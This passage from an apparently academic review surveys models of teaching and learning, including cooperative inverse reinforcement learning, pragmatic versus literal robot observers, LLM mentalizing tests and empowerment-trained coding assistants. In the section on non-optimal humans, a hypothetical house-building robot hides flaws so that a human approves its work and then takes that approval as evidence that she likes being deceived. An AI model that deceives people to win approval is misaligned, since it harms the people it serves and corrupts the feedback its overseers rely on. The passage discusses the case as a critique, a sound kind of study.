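A Bayes-optimal teacher considers every set of links the learner might know, works out how probable each set is given the learner's path, and reveals the link that would add the most points on average. A much simpler rule, the reward heuristic, is to reveal the link whose two ends are worth the most points, without considering the learner. This often works well, but it fails if the learner already knows that link or can't reach it.

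Some people taught like the Bayes-optimal teacher and others as if they were using a heuristic. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the project, adds that the most effective teachers took the learner's knowledge into account. People who practised on networks where the reward heuristic gave the right answer also relied on it more, and did worse on later networks where it was misleading.

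The researchers also tried to change how people taught. Before teaching, some participants had to mark three links that the learner might not know. This improved their teaching, and the benefit lasted after the researchers removed the extra step. Participants who had to mark links with high rewards instead shifted towards the heuristic.

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the same networks to 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Bayes-optimal teacher best explained most models' choices, and most models scored near the top of the human range. Most also had difficulty with the same networks as people did. Marking unknown links first, which had helped people, did not reliably help the models. They marked sensible links but often taught no better, or even worse, than without this step.

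Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit to the Bayes-optimal teacher does not prove that a model is reasoning about what the learner knows, because the model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that produces the same choices. They suggest testing for this with networks in which such shortcuts fail, or with learners who behave in unfamiliar ways.

The same caution applies to people, including those who showed which tiles were safe, because a belief-directed model can also fit someone who is following a good rule. The risky jumps are harder to explain by a rule, since one such as "use the jumpers more" gives no reason to choose the dangerous ones. The marking exercise is also stronger evidence than a good model fit. If drawing people's attention to what a learner doesn't know makes them teach better, at least some of them must be able to use a model of the learner but don't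 always do so. A pragmatic observer would therefore do better to treat careful teaching as likely than to assume it.

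## Teaching as part of a shared task: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the tile experiments, the number κ measured how much a teacher cared about informing an observer. The researchers had to estimate κ from people's behaviour because nothing else in the model determined it. But people usually have a reason to teach. For example, the woman who cleans slowly so that a helper can learn expects the lesson to save her time later.

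Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this reason into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it.

In CIRL, the robot's aim is always to increase the human's reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her some. A robot that instead adopted the reward function it inferred from watching her make coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have their own wishes, which employers must consider when setting incentives. The CIRL robot has no wishes of its own, so it fails to serve the human only when it doesn't know what she wants.

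### Who knows what

The game extends a Markov decision process to two players. Both can see the state of the world and what the other does, and both players' actions affect the next state. The game also has:

- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ (theta), such as the recipes the human might want
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and θ
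- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know

At the start the human learns the true θ, which then stays fixed. The robot never observes θ or the reward it is earning, so it has to learn from what the human does.

If the human's action gives the robot a better idea of θ, the robot's later actions will earn more reward, which she shares. She therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither is a goal of the game. She has nothing to gain by teaching if she will do the whole job herself or if the robot would do the right thing anyway.

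### Turning two players into one

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider what the other knows, what the other thinks they know, and so on. CIRL is easier because the only private information is the reward parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't.

To use this fact, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that covers every θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator, who knows the rule, learns something about θ from what she does.

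A coordinator could reproduce any pair of policies that the two players might follow, so finding the best pair is a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the past matters only through the decision-maker's current belief about the hidden part. Here the hidden part is θ, so the robot can act optimally using only the state of the world and its current belief about θ. If it is 80% sure that the human wants soup, it doesn't matter whether that belief came from one clear hint or five vague ones.

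Solving the single-player problem gives the best result the players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people and robots can't coordinate so perfectly. The problem can also be enormous. With four possible human actions and ten recipes, the coordinator has 4^10, or about a million, rules to choose from at every step.

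### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows how the shared reward changes what the human does. The human and the robot make office supplies, and each acts once. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

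An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, or one of each if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples will conclude that θ is below 0.5. Since it won't learn anything more, it should act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more.

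| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each lowers her reward by 0.02 on her own turn and raises it by 4.1 on the robot's. This choice is a poor demonstration of what she likes best, but it leads the robot to do what she wants.

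She should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). If she does, there will be 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. If she makes only staples, there will be 92 of them, worth 92(1 − θ), which is more than 51 only when θ is below 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry.

The robot has no reason to change its response when she adopts this policy. If she makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 0.446, and its best response is still to make 90 staples.

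The example proves that in some games, the best response to an observer that assumes expert behaviour is not expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn, even if the robot's software assumes that they won't.

The example also shows where a number like κ could come from. Informing the robot raises the value of what it makes by 4.1 when θ is 0.49, but by nothing when θ is 0.1, because the robot would make 90 staples anyway. At 0.445, the robot would ideally make 50 of each, but this would add only 0.05 and she would lose 0.11 by signalling, so she doesn't. If all values of θ are equally likely, she departs from expert behaviour about 11% of the time, and her expected total rises only from 69.0 to about 69.3.

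In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls a pair of policies, one for each player, a pedagogic equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. He proves that such a pair is not always the best one available. Suppose a robot will later have to decide whether to cross lava, which the human may like or dislike. Her demonstration contains no lava, but she can choose between two equally good routes. If she picks one at random and the robot infers nothing from her choice, neither can do better by changing alone. Both would do better if one route meant "I like lava" and the other meant "I don't", but they would have to adopt this code together.

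### Lessons on a map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching in a larger problem. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered the robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot started at a random place and acted alone. The reward in each square depended on its distance from each of several fixed points (3 or 10, depending on the game), and θ gave each point a weight between −1 and 1.

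The robot used a standard IRL method throughout, so it was a literal observer. This method looks for a reward function under which a typical route would, in total, pass about as close to each point as the demonstration did. An instructive demonstrator can take advantage of this by choosing the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the route's total closeness to each point, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward along the route. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, weighted by η.

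On one map, an expert who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas, so the robot learned the whole map much more accurately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random settings of θ and reported the averages. Regret is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the true θ. Lower numbers are better on every measure.

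| Measure | Expert, 3 points | Instructive, 3 points | Expert, 10 points | Instructive, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference between the behaviour implied by the inferred and true rewards | 5.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between the inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations were better on all three measures. With ten points, though, they reduced regret by nearly three quarters while bringing the inferred reward only slightly closer to the true one. The robot had learned enough to act well on this map, but it might still do badly where other parts of the reward mattered.

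Regret also depended on how much error the robot expected in the human's choices, and was lowest when it expected a moderate amount. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best route. A robot that expects some error can learn about θ from a detour.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real teachers would. The results therefore show how much a good lesson could help, but they don't measure the benefit of an ordinary user's lesson.

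### Cooking with a robot

The robot on the map did not know that it was being taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the human and the robot take each other into account. They also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, and used a Boltzmann formula in which the value of her action depends on the robot's belief b:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

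An action that corrects the robot's belief leads to better help later, so it has a higher Q and she is more likely to choose it. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her actions. The value of her action and the robot's interpretation of it therefore depend on each other. The researchers solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task, which avoids the endless recursion described in the previous section.

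In their example, a woman wants tomato soup but the robot believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. She can't tell the robot what she wants, and only the robot can purée tomatoes. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it makes the soup. A robot using standard IRL sees the same actions but continues to believe that she wants salad.

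Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish out of four when the robot initially assigned each dish the same probability.

| How the human chooses | Standard IRL | Teaching human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, a human who makes some errors but takes the robot's belief into account does much better than a perfect expert who ignores it. At β = 1, her actions are so noisy that teaching hardly helps. In all these calculations, the robot had the correct model of the human, including the right β.

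The pair may also have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Each button could stand for its own colour or for the other one, and either convention would work equally well as long as both players knew it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention of matching colours, and a robot would need to do the same.

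Cooking problems quickly became too large to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through all the coordinator's rules. Because the human knows θ, one can calculate her best action for each θ directly, given the robot's plan and its response to each action she might take, so the search only has to cover the robot's actions.

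With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The same calculation works for a human who isn't perfectly rational, as long as her choices depend only on the values of her actions.

Malik and colleagues examined the solutions to a problem in which soup and a sandwich both need meat and bread, but only the soup needs tomatoes. An expert who ignores the robot picks at random among the useful ingredients. If she makes bread, the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%. In the cooperative solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it which meal to make. The cooperative pair always cooked the right meal, while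 the standard IRL pair failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether real people would do this. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, after being told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would simply watch. The robots were about equally successful with two, three or four possible recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred the student, but this is weak evidence because the labels may have influenced them and most had technical backgrounds. Many said that they had behaved similarly with both robots. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she was working with.

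### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400, based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks on a small three-dimensional grid, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to the grid earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1.

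An ordinary reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, it built at most 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. AssistanceZero uses these estimates to search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does.

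Training the assistant also requires a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Their data came from 18 building sessions with five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with help from an experienced player in the other half. The table shows log loss for four of the models, measured on people's actions when building alone.

| Human model | Log loss | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
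|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The standard IRL model of human behaviour was by far the worst at predicting what people did, and it built much faster than they could. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The combination predicted almost as well and built at a realistic speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their main assistant.

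That human model took 245 actions when it built alone. With the assistant, it took 179 and completed slightly more of the house. The assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

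This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can produce useful helpers for complicated goals, but it is weaker evidence about teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed human model, so its behaviour did not adapt to inform the assistant better as the assistant improved. Any teaching in that model came from the recorded sessions. The assistant learned to use the signals people already give, but the researchers did not solve the two-sided problem that the cooking studies had solved on a small scale.

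They also suggest applying the method to chatbots, with messages as the actions and the user's task as the hidden goal. A chatbot trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

### When the human does not play optimally

The original game assumes that the human knows θ and plays as well as possible. A robot that interprets her actions on this assumption can make mistakes even if it can predict exactly what she will do, and critics of CIRL have constructed several cases where this happens.

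Suppose a woman has circular preferences, so she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she can choose from all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3. The robot considers two possibilities: B is worth 10 to her and C is worth 5, or B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. A is worth nothing in either case. The robot can offer her two options, or all three with a penalty of 1.

The robot assumes that she will pick the best option available, so it expects 10 from offering B and C and only 9 from offering all three. It offers B and C, she picks B, and it becomes confident that she likes B best. If it had offered all three, she would most often have picked C, so the robot's conclusion about her depended on which options it chose to offer.

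A robot with a realistic human model could avoid this mistake. The model would predict that she picks B from this pair in either case, so her choice would not change the robot's belief. But the designers would then have to define θ for someone whose choices don't fit any ranking. The robot's uncertainty would be justified, but it would still have no way to find out which option to give her.

A person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but needs a hint, and a robot knows the answer. If the robot assumes that she plays optimally, it also assumes that she could solve the puzzle if she wanted to, so when she gives up, it concludes that she doesn't care about solving it. If giving a hint carries any penalty, the robot never gives one.

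Suppose solving the puzzle is worth 10 to her if she cares about it and nothing if she doesn't, the robot thinks these are equally likely, and giving a hint reduces the reward by 1. A robot that knows she can't solve the puzzle alone learns nothing about whether she cares when she gives up. The expected value of a hint is therefore still 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the robot offers one. This seems a good answer to the objection, but it requires the robot to know what each person can and can't work out. Malik and colleagues' more flexible human model doesn't provide this knowledge, because the person's choices in it still depend on the true values of her actions, including the value of an answer she hasn't thought of.

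A robot builds houses, and the human either approves each house or has it torn down. If the robot builds honestly, the house is sound 80% of the time and any flaws are visible. An approved house is then worth 10 and a demolished one 0, so honest building is worth 8 on average. The robot can instead hide all the flaws. Approving such a house is worth −100 to a human who hates being manipulated and 11 to one who enjoys it.

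A robot that assumes optimal play expects a person who hates manipulation to have the house torn down, at no loss. If it gives probability p to her enjoying manipulation, it therefore values hiding the flaws at 11p, which is more than 8 once p is above 73%. But a real person can't see the flaws, so she approves the house. The robot takes her approval as proof that she enjoys being deceived, and carries on.

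If the robot knows that she will approve either way, her approval gives it no evidence. Hiding the flaws is then worth 11p − 100(1 − p), which is more than 8 only if p is above 97%. The realistic model makes the robot much more cautious, but whether the robot concludes that manipulation is wrong still depends on its initial belief and any other evidence it can find.

### What a realistic human model costs

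A realistic human model therefore helps in all three cases, but somebody has to supply it. Laidlaw and colleagues could train theirs because they had told each person which house to build, so they knew θ when they recorded the person's actions. Like the earlier methods that start from known rewards, this assumes that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue assigned ones. That may be reasonable for stacking blocks but is much less certain for choosing a career.

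A robot can also predict a person's behaviour correctly without knowing what she wants. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a forum post, describes a robot that can predict exactly what a person will do if it manipulates her and what she will do if it doesn't. She pursues a different goal in each case, and the predictions don't show which goal is really hers. To determine that, the robot needs a further assumption about which influences on her count as manipulation, but if it could already recognise them all, it wouldn't have had the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong argue more generally, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing what a person does cannot separate their reward from their irrationality.

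A commenter on the forum post objected that if a person can't work out what she wants, nobody should expect a robot to. This is a fair point about circular preferences, but it is less convincing about the house, where the person may know that she doesn't want hidden flaws and the robot's own action causes the confusion. Another comment was that the game may need an additional hidden state for the human's mind, which the robot's actions could change. In the original game, θ is fixed and the human always knows it, so the robot cannot represent having changed what she pursues.

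### Helping without inferring the goal

Perhaps an assistant could avoid some of these problems by not trying to infer what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains programming assistants to increase people's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person has little empowerment when typing the predictable end of a line of code, because almost anyone would type the same thing, but a lot when deciding what a program should do. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the person has a decision to make.

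The mathematical basis for this is an upper limit on empowerment:

I(next action; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next action | text so far)

The left side is the mutual information between the person's next action and the text that follows, or how much you can learn about one from the other. The right side is the entropy of the next action, or how unpredictable it is. A predictable action can't have much influence, so the person loses little if the assistant takes it over. An unpredictable action, such as choosing a variable's name, may still be unimportant, so the method only approximates empowerment.

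To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs off at random points. They then used a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of the program was, and kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 99%, 97% and 95%. Their combined probability is 91%, so the assistant learns to write all three. If the next piece has a probability of 30%, the total falls to 27%, and the assistant learns to stop before it. This method doesn't require people's ratings or an estimate of their goals.

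In a double-blind study of 18 programmers, Ellis and colleagues compared the empowerment assistant with an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant. In a separate test, a language model playing the programmer solved more than twice the share of problems with one of the trained assistants as with the strongest alternative.

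The tasks were all competitive programming problems, and people rejected more than 90% of suggestions even from the better assistant. The study shows that an assistant can be more pleasant to work with if it stops in the right place, but it doesn't show that empowerment is a good substitute for knowing what someone wants.

In the puzzle example, an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to give the hint without knowing whether the person cared about the solution, because the hint lets her do more. It would do worse with the dieter who pays to have no doughnuts in the house. Removing the doughnuts reduces what the dieter can bring about, so the assistant would try to keep them. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward function within an assistance game. It works best when the person would benefit from having more options, and the assistant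 has to learn something about her preferences to find out when she wouldn't.

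## When the observer misjudges whether it is being taught

The pragmatic robots that cooked well in simulation had a correct model of the human, including that she was teaching. A real robot may have no way of knowing whether a person is teaching, since many people in Malik and colleagues' pilot study said they had behaved similarly whether or not the robot expected to be taught.

A robot can read a teacher literally and miss part of the lesson, or it can assume that someone who is just doing a task is teaching and infer a lesson she never intended. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse.

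### Grass and pavement

In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may cross a lawn. It knows the pavement is always fine and thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. It then watches a woman walk to a place she can reach equally well by either route.

If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of walker take the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal walker takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic walker always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

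If she crosses the grass, any observer will conclude that it is allowed. If she takes the pavement, a literal observer gives "forbidden" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A pragmatic observer gives "forbidden" a probability of 1, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed.

Each pairing's score in the table is the average log probability that the observer assigns to the truth, so 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse.

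| Walker | Observer | Score if grass is allowed | Score if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | minus infinity | 0 | minus infinity |

The last pairing does so badly because a literal walker sometimes takes the pavement past a lawn she could have crossed, which leaves the pragmatic observer certain of something false. A literal observer watching a teacher makes a much milder mistake, because it draws the right conclusion too weakly.

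This scoring rule penalises false certainty as harshly as possible. If we count only correct guesses, the two observers tie, because both guess "forbidden" whenever they see her on the pavement. Both are right every time with a teacher and 75% of the time with a literal walker. The literal observer's extra doubt is useful only if the robot can act on it, for example by asking.

It also matters over repeated walks. Suppose both observers assume a 1% chance that she uses the wrong surface by accident, and a literal walker passes an allowed lawn ten times, crossing the grass on five of them. For the pragmatic observer, each walk on the pavement multiplies the odds of "forbidden" by 99 and each walk on the grass divides them by 99, so after ten walks its probability of "forbidden" is back at 50%. The literal observer treats the pavement as weak evidence for "forbidden" (about 2 to 1) and the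 grass as strong evidence for "allowed" (50 to 1), and ends up favouring "allowed" by about 10 million to 1.

More data does correct the opposite mistake, where the observer doesn't realise it is being taught. If a teacher takes the pavement past a forbidden lawn five times, the literal observer favours "forbidden" by about 30 to 1.

### Why the ranking holds in other tasks

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in any common-payoff game, meaning any game in which the human and the robot share the same payoff. Assistance games are one example. Call the literal human H₀, the pedagogic human H₁, the literal robot R₀ and the pragmatic robot R₁, and let U be the average payoff for a pair. Then

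U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀, because that is the robot she is trying to teach.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof only requires the teacher to do at least as well with the literal robot as she would by ignoring it, so she need not be perfect. The same argument works further up the hierarchy, for a teacher who plans for a pragmatic robot and a robot that expects such a teacher.

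The first and third lines require each robot to have an exact model of the human it expects. This is true of the walkers above by construction, but probably not of any real person.

The second line can fail if the teacher misjudges her audience. For example, an observer who doesn't realise that a slow cleaning demonstration is a lesson may conclude that the teacher loves scrubbing. This doesn't seem to have happened in the tile task, where even the standard IRL methods that Ho and colleagues tried learned more from showing.

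The theorem is also limited because it compares pairs that differ in both the robot and the human, whereas a designer chooses only the robot. Suppose a fraction q of users teach. Switching from a literal to a pragmatic robot gains U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) with each teacher and loses U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) with everyone else. The theorem implies that neither difference is negative, but not which is larger. A designer who cares only about the worst case should choose the literal robot, but one who cares about the average needs to know q and both differences.

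### When the literal robot cannot be corrected

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a small building task in which the gain from a pragmatic robot can be larger than the loss. One block stands on top of another. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places one block, then the robot places one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

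Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 25%. A literal human who wants the wide shape starts at the side, and one who wants the L is equally likely to start at the side or on top. With a literal robot, a human who wants the wide shape can't get it, wherever she starts. If she starts at the side, the robot raises the probability of the wide shape to only 40%, so it puts its block on top and completes an L. If she starts on top, it also completes an L.

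Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however reliably the human chooses. When b is below 1/3, this maximum is below 1/2.

A pragmatic robot reads a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, and a block on top as a request for the L. With a human who uses this code it always builds the right thing, and the code costs her nothing because both starting moves are equally good for the L. But a literal human who wants the L starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. If the human really does want the wide shape a quarter of the time, the average scores are:

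| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 1.5 | 2 |
| Literal | 1.5 | 1.25 |

These scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 with a teacher and loses only 0.25 with a literal human, so it is better on average if more than a third of users teach. The required share depends heavily on how surprising the request is. If the human wants the wide shape only 10% of the time, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than 78% of users teach.

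Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan with an argument that doesn't depend on how many people teach. They say that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control. A literal human who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot could have got the L by starting on top, and may learn to do so next time. With the literal robot, she could never get the wide shape, whatever she did. I find this fairly convincing for a robot that someone uses every day, but less so for a stranger's first attempt.

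The code also depends on the human choosing fairly reliably. A teacher who wants the wide shape has little reason to start at the side if she imagines a literal robot that will build an L anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having her assume that the robot sometimes errs, which gives the side block a slightly better chance. With β = 1 for both players, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape from 25% to only about 40%, which is no higher than the literal robot's maximum. With β = 5 for the human, it rises to about 86%. They did not test whether real people would use the code.

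### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on people's demonstrations from the Do and Show conditions of the tile task. A simulated robot watched each demonstration and guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was true.

As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when both were paired with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, but it means the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage in the situation it was designed for.

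The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the trouble must come from how real teachers differ from that model. One possibility is that some people in the teaching condition weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

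When only 70% of the simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also mixed the two models within each person, so that she chooses each step pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The single α that best fitted the whole group was 0.5, and at that value the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate in simulation. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted a real participant, accuracy again fell to 90%. These individual values tended to cluster towards 0 and 1, so the average α describes most participants poorly.

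But even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would beat the literal one. Mixed populations explain only part of the gap, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other departures from the model, which they could not identify. They suggest designers might do better to build simple robots that are easy to teach than robots that rely on delicate assumptions about their teachers.

Other results from the same demonstrations are more favourable to pragmatic interpretation. Ho and colleagues ran their own observer models on them and got results broadly similar to those of human observers, who did slightly better when they expected to be taught. The disagreement may be partly due to scoring, because Ho and colleagues measured the probability given to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan's robot had to get all three colours right. Another weakness is that Milli and Dragan took their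 parameters from an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to make simulated routes look like human ones. Parameters chosen for that purpose don't necessarily produce good inferences.

Human observers also seem to cope with being misinformed. Ho and colleagues told some participants that their partner was trying to show them something when the partner had only been doing the task. If mistaking a doer for a teacher were very harmful, these participants should have been less accurate than those who were told the same thing and watched real teachers. The researchers found no significant difference, perhaps because people don't take such an instruction as literally as a pragmatic robot would.

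### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model did not improve its inferences. The model mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it predicted real teachers far better than either pure model.

They show how this can happen with a small example, which I retell using ingredients in place of symbols. Of nine people cooking, three want soup and six want salad. An observer sees the first ingredient each person takes and has two models to choose from.

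| The person wants | What people took | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 stock, 1 tomatoes | stock 2/3, tomatoes 1/3 | stock 2/3, tomatoes 1/3 |
| Salad | 2 tomatoes, 4 lettuce | tomatoes 1/3, lettuce 2/3 | tomatoes 2/3, lettuce 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed proportions exactly. It gives the nine choices a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times model B's probability of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

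To infer what people want, the observer starts by treating soup and salad as equally likely. Stock and lettuce then reveal the dish with certainty under both models, so only the three people who took tomatoes matter. Model A gives each of them a 1/2 chance of wanting what they really want, and the probability of getting all three right is 1/8, or 12.5%. Model B gives salad a probability of 2/3, so its figure is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 14.8%. The worse predictor makes the better inferences. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, a slip that would reverse the result.)

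Model B does better here because two errors cancel out. The observer wrongly assumes that soup is as popular as salad, and model B exaggerates how often salad-makers take tomatoes. If the observer knew that two thirds of people wanted salad, model A would score 14.8% and model B 12.8%.

Wrong starting probabilities can't explain the failure in the tile task, because each participant played one round with each of the eight reward functions and the robot treated them as equally likely. Even with the right starting probabilities, a model that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring the reward function. Bayes' rule uses only how much more likely an action is under one reward function than under another, while a prediction score also improves when a model predicts details that have nothing to do with the reward.

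Suppose a woman dawdles on 90% of her walks, regardless of where she wants to go, and turns towards the place she prefers 70% of the time. One model has the correct rate of dawdling but treats her turns as random. Another has the correct rate for her turns but sets the rate of dawdling at 50%. The first model predicts her walks better, giving them a typical probability of 36% compared with 27% for the second, but we can't use it to infer where she wants to go.

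Milli and Dragan suggest instead choosing models by how well they infer rewards. This is harder to calculate and requires demonstrations from people whose rewards the researcher already knows.

### Learners that gain from being pragmatic

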